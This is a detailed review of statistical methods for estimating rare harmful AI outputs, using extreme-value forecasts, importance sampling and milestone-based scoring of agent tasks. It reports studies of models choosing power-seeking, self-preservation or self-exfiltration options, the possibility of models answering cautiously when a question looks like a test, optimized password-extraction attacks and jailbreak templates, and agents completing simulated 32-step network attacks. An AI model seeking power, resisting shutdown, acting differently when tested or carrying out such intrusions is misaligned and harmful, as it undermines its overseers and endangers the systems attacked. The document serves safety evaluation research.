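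The error of 0.17 isn't comparable to the 1.7 for fixed sentences. With 100 to 500 answers per query, the lowest measurable rate above zero is between 0.2% and 1%, so the worst query's rate always falls within about three orders of magnitude, whereas fixed-sentence probabilities have no such floor. The deployments were also smaller. The test does show that the straight line isn't limited to the probability of one sentence, although some of the sampled curves were only roughly straight. It supports forecasts of uncommon behavior, but not of behavior so rare that a few hundred samples per query would find nothing.

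Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed by dropping queries once they are clearly not among the ten worst, or by using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues later combined importance sampling with a forecast for unseen queries, which removes the need for a handcrafted sentence.

### Power-seeking and other multiple-choice answers

The same method can forecast misaligned choices in ordinary use, with no attacker. Developers adapt a model to a job with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. A few system prompts among many thousands might make a model more inclined to seek power. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and 15 tones of voice. It also wrote 107 questions with two options each: 41 on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation (avoiding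 being taken offline) and 33 on self-exfiltration (moving its own weights or other important information elsewhere).

Here the system prompt is the "query" that varies, and the elicitation probability is the probability that the model answers with the letter of the misaligned option. A single forward pass gives this probability exactly, as with the yes-or-no risk questions that Held and colleagues gave their base models. The researchers tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

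| Worst-query forecasts | Gumbel-tail: absolute error | Gumbel-tail: log error | Log-normal: absolute error | Log-normal: log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| No evaluation prompt above 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Averages over sets of ten questions | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Anthropic highlights the top row, where the Gumbel-tail method's absolute error is less than half the baseline's. But many of those cases are easy to forecast, because if some system prompt in the evaluation already makes the misaligned option likely, the worst of 90,000 can't be much worse. The developer also doesn't need a forecast to see the problem. The middle row covers cases where the evaluation found no system prompt under which the model would choose the misaligned option, and there the method's advantage is much smaller. When Jones and colleagues combined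 the answers to ten questions about the same trait into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

The Gumbel-tail method did much better on behavior frequency, here the share of system prompts under which the model prefers the misaligned option. Its average log error was 1.05, against 4.10 for the baseline. An error of 1.05 is still a factor of 11, so if the method forecasts one system prompt in 10,000, the true share could easily be one in 1,000.

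Jones and colleagues caution that the questions are few and synthetic, and that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behavior on open-ended prompts. The forecast can't be better than the measure it extrapolates, so if a model picks the cautious option whenever a question looks like a test, an accurate forecast will show only that it would keep doing so over 90,000 system prompts.

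### When the evaluation misses the worst kind of query

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This excludes attackers who adjust their queries after seeing the model's answers, and users who find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the ten highest scores lie on the straight part of the tail. The tail of a normal distribution of scores bends at any realistic sample size, even though the distribution belongs to the Gumbel family in the limit.

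Drawing the evaluation and deployment sets from the same distribution isn't enough if the most dangerous queries are of a rare kind that the evaluation misses. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which a system prompt tells a small model to keep a password secret and users try to extract it. They chose the game because repeating the dangerous-substance test would have meant releasing material that could help people do harm. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimized against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast's typical error was about 1.8 orders of magnitude. When the evaluation used only the mildest kind of prompt, the error rose to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low for 67 of 70 combinations of password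 and training run.

Schwarzer and Niekum built that example to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They took 85,601 messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes.

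This is the opposite of the bias that Jones and colleagues found, probably because their queries were much more alike. One model wrote all their queries for a substance from a single set of instructions, whereas real traffic mixes many topics and intentions, and a few unusual messages can score far above the rest. The new test was also harsher because its evaluation set had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores include nearly a quarter of the data, too large a share to represent the tail well. Still, a developer forecasting from real usage should expect mixed traffic and shouldn't count on the forecast being too high.

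Another limit is that Jones and colleagues' worst-query tests covered at most a 900-fold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They argue that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes, but a kind of query too rare to appear even once in 90,000 could still appear thousands of times in a billion.

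### From more queries to larger models

Jones and colleagues pooled their forecast errors for misuse across the four models, so their results don't show whether accuracy changes with model size or whether the risk itself grows. Their closest test of a comparison between models was in automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. They used forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from the more expensive Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. Accuracy rose to 79% when the outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100. Comparisons between neighboring model sizes may often involve smaller differences than that.

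Schwarzer and Niekum used the eleven open models, which vary widely in size, to study the forecast's error rather than the trend in risk. They found no consistent relation between error and model size. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast for Qwen3 was too low by a factor of 8 at 0.6 billion parameters, 46 at 1.7 billion and 19 at 32 billion. For Gemma 3, it was too low by a factor of 55 at 270 million parameters, 5 at 1 billion and 246 at 27 billion. Such uneven errors would distort a scaling curve built from the forecasts. If the 1-billion and 27-billion Gemma models had those errors at the same deployment size, the curve would understate the growth in risk between them by a factor of about 50.

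To compare sizes, evaluators would give the same queries to a family of models trained on the same data by the same recipe. They would fit a line for each model and check whether its slope and intercept change smoothly with size. They would need both numbers because the model that looks more dangerous at a small number of queries can look less dangerous at a large number. For example, a model whose top 1% of queries reach 1 in 100,000 and whose top 0.1% reach about 1 in 32,000 looks ten times as dangerous at 100 queries as the model in the worked example. At 100,000 queries, its forecast is about 0.0002, while the forecast for the model in the worked example is 0.017, more than 70 times as high.

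The evaluators would then predict the largest model's line from the smaller models' lines and compare the prediction with a direct measurement. Repeating the fit on resampled queries and on several training runs per size would show how much of any trend is noise. As with any likelihood, they would also need a harmless sentence for comparison and sampled answers from at least some of the models to link the harmful sentence's probability to the rate of usable harmful answers.

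## Estimating very rare harmful answers from few samples

Anthropic's researchers based their forecasts on each query's elicitation probability, but for the rarest harms they had to use the probability of one fixed sentence instead. Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probability itself, which covers every wording the judge would count as harmful. Angell and colleagues applied it to five open models and checked the results against brute-force sampling.

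### 10,000 answers to every request

The brute-force runs used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, without jailbreaks. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0. A small judge model trained for the task scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
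|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the count rose from one request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding, with five requests each. Their ranking reversed past 1,000 samples per request, which implies that Qwen2.5-7B has more requests with fairly high harm rates and Llama-3.1-8B has more with very low ones. Which model is safer therefore depends on how often people will repeat a request.

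The five models differ in more than size, because they come from four developers who used different training text and post-training. Three of them have 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet their results after resampling range from 17.9% to 74.0%. Phi-4, the largest at 14 billion, falls inside that range. Results vary too much between models of nearly the same size to fit a scaling curve to the table.

### From an expectation to a weighted average

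Importance sampling draws answers from a second model, called the proposal. Here the proposal is an altered version of the target model (the one under test) in which harmful answers are more common. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target model gives answer y to prompt x, let q(y | x) be the same probability for the proposal, and let J(x, y) be 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q turns a sum over the target model's answers into an average over the proposal's:

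$$P(\text{behavior} \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,J(x,y) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,J(x,y) = E_{y \sim q}\big[w(y)\,J(x,y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The weight w(y) corrects for how much more often the proposal gives answer y than the target model does. The evaluator draws n answers from the proposal, has the judge rate them, and uses teacher forcing to compute the probability of each harmful answer under the target model. The estimate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by n. It is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target model can.

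Suppose the target model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal does so 1 time in 5. If the proposal makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, each one has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The number of harmful answers typically varies by about 9 either way, so the estimate is typically off by about 9%. With 500 samples from the target model instead, the chance of seeing no harmful answer would be 95%. It would take about 1.25 million samples from that model to reach an error of 9%.

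Savings this large require equal weights, which real proposals don't have. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences build up over a long answer. If the target model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the proposal does, the answer's weight is about 17,000. Altering the proposal more strongly produces more harmful answers but also more uneven weights. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose one compromise proposal for each target model, then used it for all the requests.

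### How well the estimates matched brute force

Most estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request agreed closely with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. For probabilities near 1 in 10,000, 500 proposal samples were enough. The reported 10- to 20-fold saving in samples doesn't count the work of building and choosing the proposal. Importance sampling with 500 samples also gave nonzero risk estimates for more requests than ordinary sampling did with 1,000.

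The comparison leaves out every request for which brute force found no harmful answers, which is 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. For the remaining requests, the brute-force estimate can still be imprecise. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Leaving out the zeros also biases the comparison. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and when it does, brute force estimates the rate at 1 in 10,000 or more. A perfect importance-sampling estimate would then look at least ten times too low.

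Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), which can appear without any harmful request. For each trait, they put 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an invented octopus, to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted only if both scores reached 50 out of 100. The coherence requirement excludes garbled text from an altered model. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait. Because the researchers picked questions that invite these failings, the measured rates are a poor guide to how often they occur in ordinary conversations.

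### When the proposal misses a kind of harmful answer

A proposal can produce many harmful answers and still give a bad estimate. Suppose the target model gives harmful answers with a total probability of 0.0001, some presented as fiction and others as plain instructions. The table compares a proposal that raises the probability of both kinds by the same factor with one that produces mostly fiction.

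| | Fiction | Plain instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target model | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |
| Probability under the even proposal | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Weight under the even proposal | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Probability under the uneven proposal | 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| Weight under the uneven proposal | 0.0001 | 8 |

Both proposals give a harmful answer about one time in five. But 500 samples from the uneven one will contain no plain instructions 99.5% of the time, which gives an estimate near 0.00002, five times too low. If one sample does contain them, its weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.016, 160 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still exactly right, but an evaluator who runs the test once will get an estimate that is far off.

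The variance formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separates the two sources of error. If P is the true probability and r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, the variance of an estimate from n samples is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{P^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right],$$

where D measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful answers differs from the target model's. D is zero for the even proposal and about 12,800 for the uneven one. With 500 samples, the typical error is 9% of the true value for the even proposal and about 1,100% for the uneven one. Ordinary sampling would have an error of about 450%, so the uneven proposal is worse than none.

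Yang and colleagues point out that a single batch can hide this failure. In the example, a typical batch contains about 100 harmful answers with identical weights, so any check based on those weights would make the estimate look very precise. The proposal almost never gives the answers that would reveal the problem. The risk is greatest when people build the proposal from known examples of harmful answers, as Angell and colleagues did, because the proposal may favor answers that resemble those examples.

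### An estimate of 5 in a trillion

Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are far too small to check by ordinary sampling. They estimated a probability of 5 × 10^-12 that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. At that rate, it would take about 200 billion samples on average to see one harmful answer, so finding none in 10,000 neither supports nor contradicts the estimate.

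There is good reason to doubt that the true value is this low. The estimate includes the judge's false alarms, so a true value this low would require the judge to wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 billion of Phi-4's ordinary answers to this request. That is hard to believe of a judge that is a small model. More likely, the proposal seldom produced the answers that the judge would flag by mistake, and it may have missed some truly harmful answers too.

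An evaluator can't confirm such an estimate without a lot of computation, but can sometimes refute it by finding a single harmful answer more probable than the estimate. The natural logarithm of 5 × 10^-12 is about −26, so any harmful answer with a log-probability above −26 would prove the estimate too low. Teacher forcing gives the log-probability of any candidate answer in a single forward pass. Finding no such answer proves little, since the probabilities of thousands of less likely answers could add up to much more than the estimate.

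### The same request in other words

Estimates for single requests also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword each request 25 times without trying to get around refusal training. It declined to reword four requests about biological threats, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. They estimated by importance sampling that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

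| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior over gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

Llama-3.1-8B is 28,000 times as likely as Phi-4 to give a harmful answer to the first request in its original wording. The two models are about equally likely to do so when each is given the rewording most likely to make it answer harmfully. A scaling curve based on one wording per request could therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with model size.

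The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked with ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording does make harmful answers more likely, though some rewordings also softened the request. For example, one original request was for help with a credit card dispute meant to "trick" a shop into a refund, while the new version left out the trickery and was about how to proceed legally.

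### From tested queries to new ones

Since one wording says so little, Angell and colleagues also used the whole set of estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of the tested queries have an elicitation probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries does. The formula uses the measured distribution directly, without the fitted tail in Anthropic's forecasts, so if none of the tested queries exceeds the threshold τ, it predicts zero risk for any number of new queries n.

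To test the formula, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment set. The predictions matched the deployment set well at several thresholds. But each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request appeared in both sets, and predicting results for entirely new requests would be harder. The deployment values were also importance-sampling estimates, so if the proposal missed the same kind of harmful answer in both sets, comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

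### Rare events with known probabilities

To test whether a method works below 1 in 10,000, researchers need events whose probability they can measure another way. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two or four layers, which are small enough to measure by brute force. They estimated the probability that a random input, such as a string of English words, would make a chosen token the model's most probable next token. Their randomness therefore comes from the input, whereas Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and let the answer vary. Wu and Hilton established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and kept tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

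One group of methods used importance sampling, drawing inputs that favored the chosen token. The other group, called activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on random inputs and estimated the probability from its tail. One activation extrapolation method split each input's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases. It assumed the two parts were independent and counted how often the chosen token ranked first among these cases.

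Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output. Extrapolation can give an estimate above zero even if nobody has found such an input, which would be valuable for harms that importance sampling has not yet produced. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule also suits safety work, since it penalizes an estimate ten times too low about five times as heavily as one ten times too high. However, they adjusted every method's output with a correction fitted to known probabilities, which an evaluator of a real rare harm wouldn't have.

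A different approach moves gradually toward rare answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. They measured how often its 100-token continuations of one prompt were unusually hard to read, or had unusually high or low log-probabilities. Their method, Markov chain sampling, cuts off the end of a continuation and has the model generate a new one, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors extreme scores. Repeating this with an increasingly strong bias toward extreme scores produces many rare continuations. Because the evaluator knows how strong each bias was, they can correct for it and estimate the original probabilities.

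The chains used about 400 million tokens per measure, the same as ordinary sampling, but reached values that were orders of magnitude rarer. Dorman and colleagues reported confidence intervals and discarded samples from chains that hadn't settled. In the far tail, doubling the number of steps still changed some estimates by nearly their full size, so only their order of magnitude is reliable. The chains also produced continuations that repeated "ru" dozens of times. The model gave these a high probability, a failure that couldn't have been predicted from the training stories.

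The chain method works well for readability because the score shows whether one continuation is closer to the extreme than another. If a judge only labels answers "harmful" or "harmless", its labels can't guide the chain until it reaches a harmful answer. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a substitute score that rises smoothly as answers get closer to the behavior. When Yang and colleagues tried the chain method on events with known probabilities, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

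Yang and colleagues tested their own importance-sampling method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. The tests that were easiest to verify checked whether certain tokens appeared in the output. In those tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including the work of preparing the proposal. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. This is good evidence that importance sampling can measure very rare events, but a judge's decisions about harm are less reliable than a software check for tokens.

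### Adding up the harmful branches

Searching the tree of possible answers requires no weights, because every branch has a known probability. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether their score, the total probability of the harmful branches in an eight-token tree, predicts how often a model's sampled answers are harmful. They put each of 30 harmful requests into 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 answers to each of the 540 prompts, and had a different judge rate the answers. The rank correlation between the tree score and the share of harmful answers was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.61 for Mistral-7B and 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B.

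The score is therefore informative about which prompts are more dangerous. But the test used jailbreaks, under which harmful answers are common. With 100 samples, it can't distinguish between rates well below 1%, so it doesn't show that a score of 0.002 on a plain request is more accurate than a count of zero. The ranking of models also depends on the prompts. Mistral-7B had by far the highest score on plain requests, but under each request's worst template it scored 0.78, while both Qwen models scored 0.91.

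The two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, are the closest this work comes to a size comparison. They had the same score on plain requests and almost the same score under the worst templates. Two sizes can't establish a trend, and Qwen2.5-7B was also the judge for the tree scores, including its own.

Unlike importance sampling, the similar search by Nazeri and colleagues gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, provided the judge labels the branches correctly. They tested a few individual prompts on Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4. The judge was mostly a list of three keywords, so an answer could count as harmful just for mentioning one of them.

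For Phi-4 and a request for the ingredients of an explosive, a search with 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion on the probability of a harmful answer at a temperature of 1.0. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 26%, since 1,000 tokens are enough for only about a dozen answers. The two bounds are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a far wider gap than for Llama-3.2-3B. Comparing lower bounds across model sizes would be misleading, because a higher one for a larger model may mean only that the search worked better on it. They are more useful for checking importance sampling, since an estimate below a proven lower bound must be wrong.

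### What a comparison across sizes would need

As with the other methods, a scaling curve requires a family of models trained with the same recipe, the same requests and temperature for every model, and a judge that is equally accurate at every size. Evaluators should also average over the same set of wordings for each model, because a single rewording can change an estimate by more than any plausible effect of model size.

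Each model also needs its own proposal, since an altered version of the smallest model would be a poor proposal for the largest. Even separate proposals can differ in quality. Suppose a small and a large model are equally likely to give harmful answers, but the small model's proposal covers 90% of the probability of its harmful answers and the large model's covers only 10%. A typical batch will then make the large model look nine times safer than the small one, and the curve will slope downward with model size.

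Confidence intervals calculated from one batch can't reveal this problem, because they reflect only the answers sampled from the proposal. Evaluators could measure uncertainty better by building several proposals independently for each model and reporting the spread of their estimates alongside the average. They could also pool the harmful answers found across the model family and use teacher forcing to score each one under every target model and its proposal. A very large weight would show that the proposal gives that answer far too little probability, even if the answer had never been sampled from it. For the requests with the highest estimated rates, evaluators could check the estimates directly with a few thousand ordinary samples.

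## Partial credit in tests of dangerous agent tasks

Importance sampling and the other methods covered so far score a single answer. An agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and read the results, may act hundreds of times before it finishes a task. Its chance of success is a sum over every run that works, where each run alternates between the model's actions a and the environment's replies o:

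$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{\text{successful runs}} \; \prod_{t} P_{\text{model}}(a_t \mid h_t)\; P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Here h_t is everything that happened before action t. Teacher forcing gives only the model's part of the product. The environment's replies are tokens in the model's input, but the environment determines their probability, so the evaluator has to leave them out of the log-probability. A recorded reply is also valid only after the action that produced it.

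The larger problem is that an agent can solve a task in many different ways. As with long written answers, any one exact solution is extremely improbable, even if the agent succeeds half the time. Evaluators have therefore mostly turned to partial credit.

### Multiplying the milestones

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two forms of partial credit in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They first ran the whole task several times. If the agent never succeeded, they divided the task into milestones and started the agent at each one, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimate is the product of the success rates:

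$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i).$$

Suppose a task has three milestones, and an agent attempts each one 100 times, passing the first 30 times, the second 20 times and the third 5 times. Its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.3%. At that rate, 100 attempts at the whole task would produce no successes 74% of the time.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, showed that splitting a task this way reduces the variance of the estimate. With N runs per milestone, milestone success rates p_i and a true overall rate p equal to their product,

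$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{p^2}{N}\sum_i\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right) \;\le\; \frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

The right-hand side is the variance from N attempts at the whole task. In the example, the typical error falls from about 180% of the true value to about 50%. (The formula leaves out some small terms, but the inequality holds with them included.)

To check for bias, they needed tasks with success rates high enough to measure directly. They chose ten harmless ones, such as working out who failed to bring a present to a gift exchange, and used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times, starting each attempt at a later milestone from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one. The table shows six of the tasks, with the estimates from expert best-of-N, Phuong and colleagues' other method.

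| Task | Milestones | Correct at every milestone | Milestone estimate | Correct final answer | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles hidden in folders | 5 | 46% | 39.2% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Gas volumes | 2 | 58% | 55.6% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Sales data | 2 | 73% | 76.9% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Debugging | 2 | 30% | 36.4% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Editing a program twice | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.8% |
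| Doubling a number | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96% | 0.4% |

When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell inside the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate was above the interval for seven tasks. Two of those seven rates were above it by less than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 runs, but the largest gaps were far too big to be noise. On the folder puzzles, the agent succeeded 79% of the time, while the interval's upper bound was 47.7%.

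The method's estimates are too low because it counts only runs that follow the evaluator's route. Agents skipped steps, guessed, or solved a step without submitting it, and one worked in marathons per hour where the milestone expected kilometers per hour. A constant correction can't fix the error, since the estimate was half the measured rate for the folder puzzles and one thirtieth of it for the program edits. More capable agents will probably find more alternative routes. If so, the estimates would fall further below the measured rates as models grow, and the scaling curve would be too flat.

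### Starting in the middle

The estimate also depends on what work the evaluator has the later milestones start from. In the program-editing task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor, so runs that continued from them mostly failed. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution to the first raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%.

A human-written start can also cause an underestimate. Suppose an agent finds a good plan in one run out of 20 and passes all three milestones with that plan but none without it. If each milestone is tested from a fresh human-written start, the agent passes each one 5% of the time, and multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 8,000, when the true rate is 1 in 20. Continuing from the agent's own successful runs would avoid this error, because the plan would carry over. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses a similar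 example of a shared cause to show why limits on average success rates aren't enough.

Multiplying step success rates can instead overstate a model's ability when the hard part is deciding what the steps should be, since the evaluator has already done that. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test for this in mathematics. The evaluator first checks that a model can solve each step of a problem at least once in eight tries. The model then gets the whole problem, first alone, then with a description of the steps, and finally with the answers to the steps as well. A model that succeeds only once it has the description can carry out the steps but failed to work out what they should be.

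If an agent fails every run at every milestone, the product of its measured success rates is zero, and researchers can only put an upper limit on its chance of completing the task. On a task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues started by assuming that every success rate was equally likely, and put the chance of completing one trial below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% credibility.

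*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyzes this record for an agent that keeps retrying. Suppose we want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever finishing. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the claim for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent must pass every milestone in a fixed order, and that it never does better in deployment than it did from the prepared starts. The comparison of milestone estimates with measured rates gives good reason to doubt both assumptions.

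### Counting how much help an expert gives

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent generates N next actions, the software sorts them from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The factors for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and the factors for all positions add up to 1.

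If the expert picks positions 1, 1, 3 and 2 in a four-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 288. The expert supplied about 8.2 bits of information.

Højmark and colleagues point out that this is a form of importance sampling with the wrong weights. If almost every action the agent might take would work, the weight for that step should be close to 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2. Ten trivial steps therefore bring the estimate below 0.1%, even for an agent that never fails. In their tests, an agent that succeeded 96% of the time at repeatedly doubling a number got an estimate of 0.4%, which is 1/2 to the eighth power. The estimates were below the final-answer rate on all ten tasks and had little correlation with it. The researchers left failed runs out of the averages, and including them might have lowered the estimates further.

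Rescaling can't repair the method, because adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate without making the task harder. A long easy task and a short hard one can therefore get the same score. Comparisons between models are also distorted, since an agent that finishes in five steps can score at most 1/32 and one that takes ten can score at most 1/1,024, even if both always succeed. A larger model that only does more per step would appear to have improved greatly.

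### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses a simpler form of partial credit. Its simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. AISI averages the number of steps a model completes and doesn't convert the result into a probability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computation spent on a run and showed no plateau.

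In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model had completed all 32 steps. No model had done so before.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the lower figure for GPT-5.5, and the step count is from The Decoder. The higher figure is from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, which also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, but the newer version also completed the industrial attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

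The step count was useful while every model's completion rate was zero, because it showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. But it was a poor predictor of when the first complete run would happen. Mythos Preview's average of 22 includes three runs of 32 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged only about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. An evaluator who waited for the average to approach 32 would have noticed the danger only after a model had completed the task.

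AISI has only two of these simulations, so it doesn't fit trends over time to them. It uses a suite of shorter tasks for that, and in February it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. The models come from different developers and differ in far more than size, so neither the simulations nor the task suite gives a scaling curve.

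### When step counts mislead

The steps in the simulated attack are not equally hard. Bowley (2026) reports in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 15.6 of the 32 steps per run. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, that average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step. A run would then have a 58% chance of completing at least 11 steps and a 20% chance of completing all 32, but in Bowley's data every run completed at least 11 and none completed more than 22.

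Easy early steps give every model credit that has little to do with danger. In a ten-step task, for example, all models might pass the first six steps, find step seven hard, and find the last three easy. A model that passes step seven 1 time in 100 would average 6.04 steps, and one that passes it 1 time in 10 would average 6.4. The second model completes the attack ten times as often, but its average is only 0.36 steps higher. An evaluator who tracked the success rate at step seven would see the tenfold difference.

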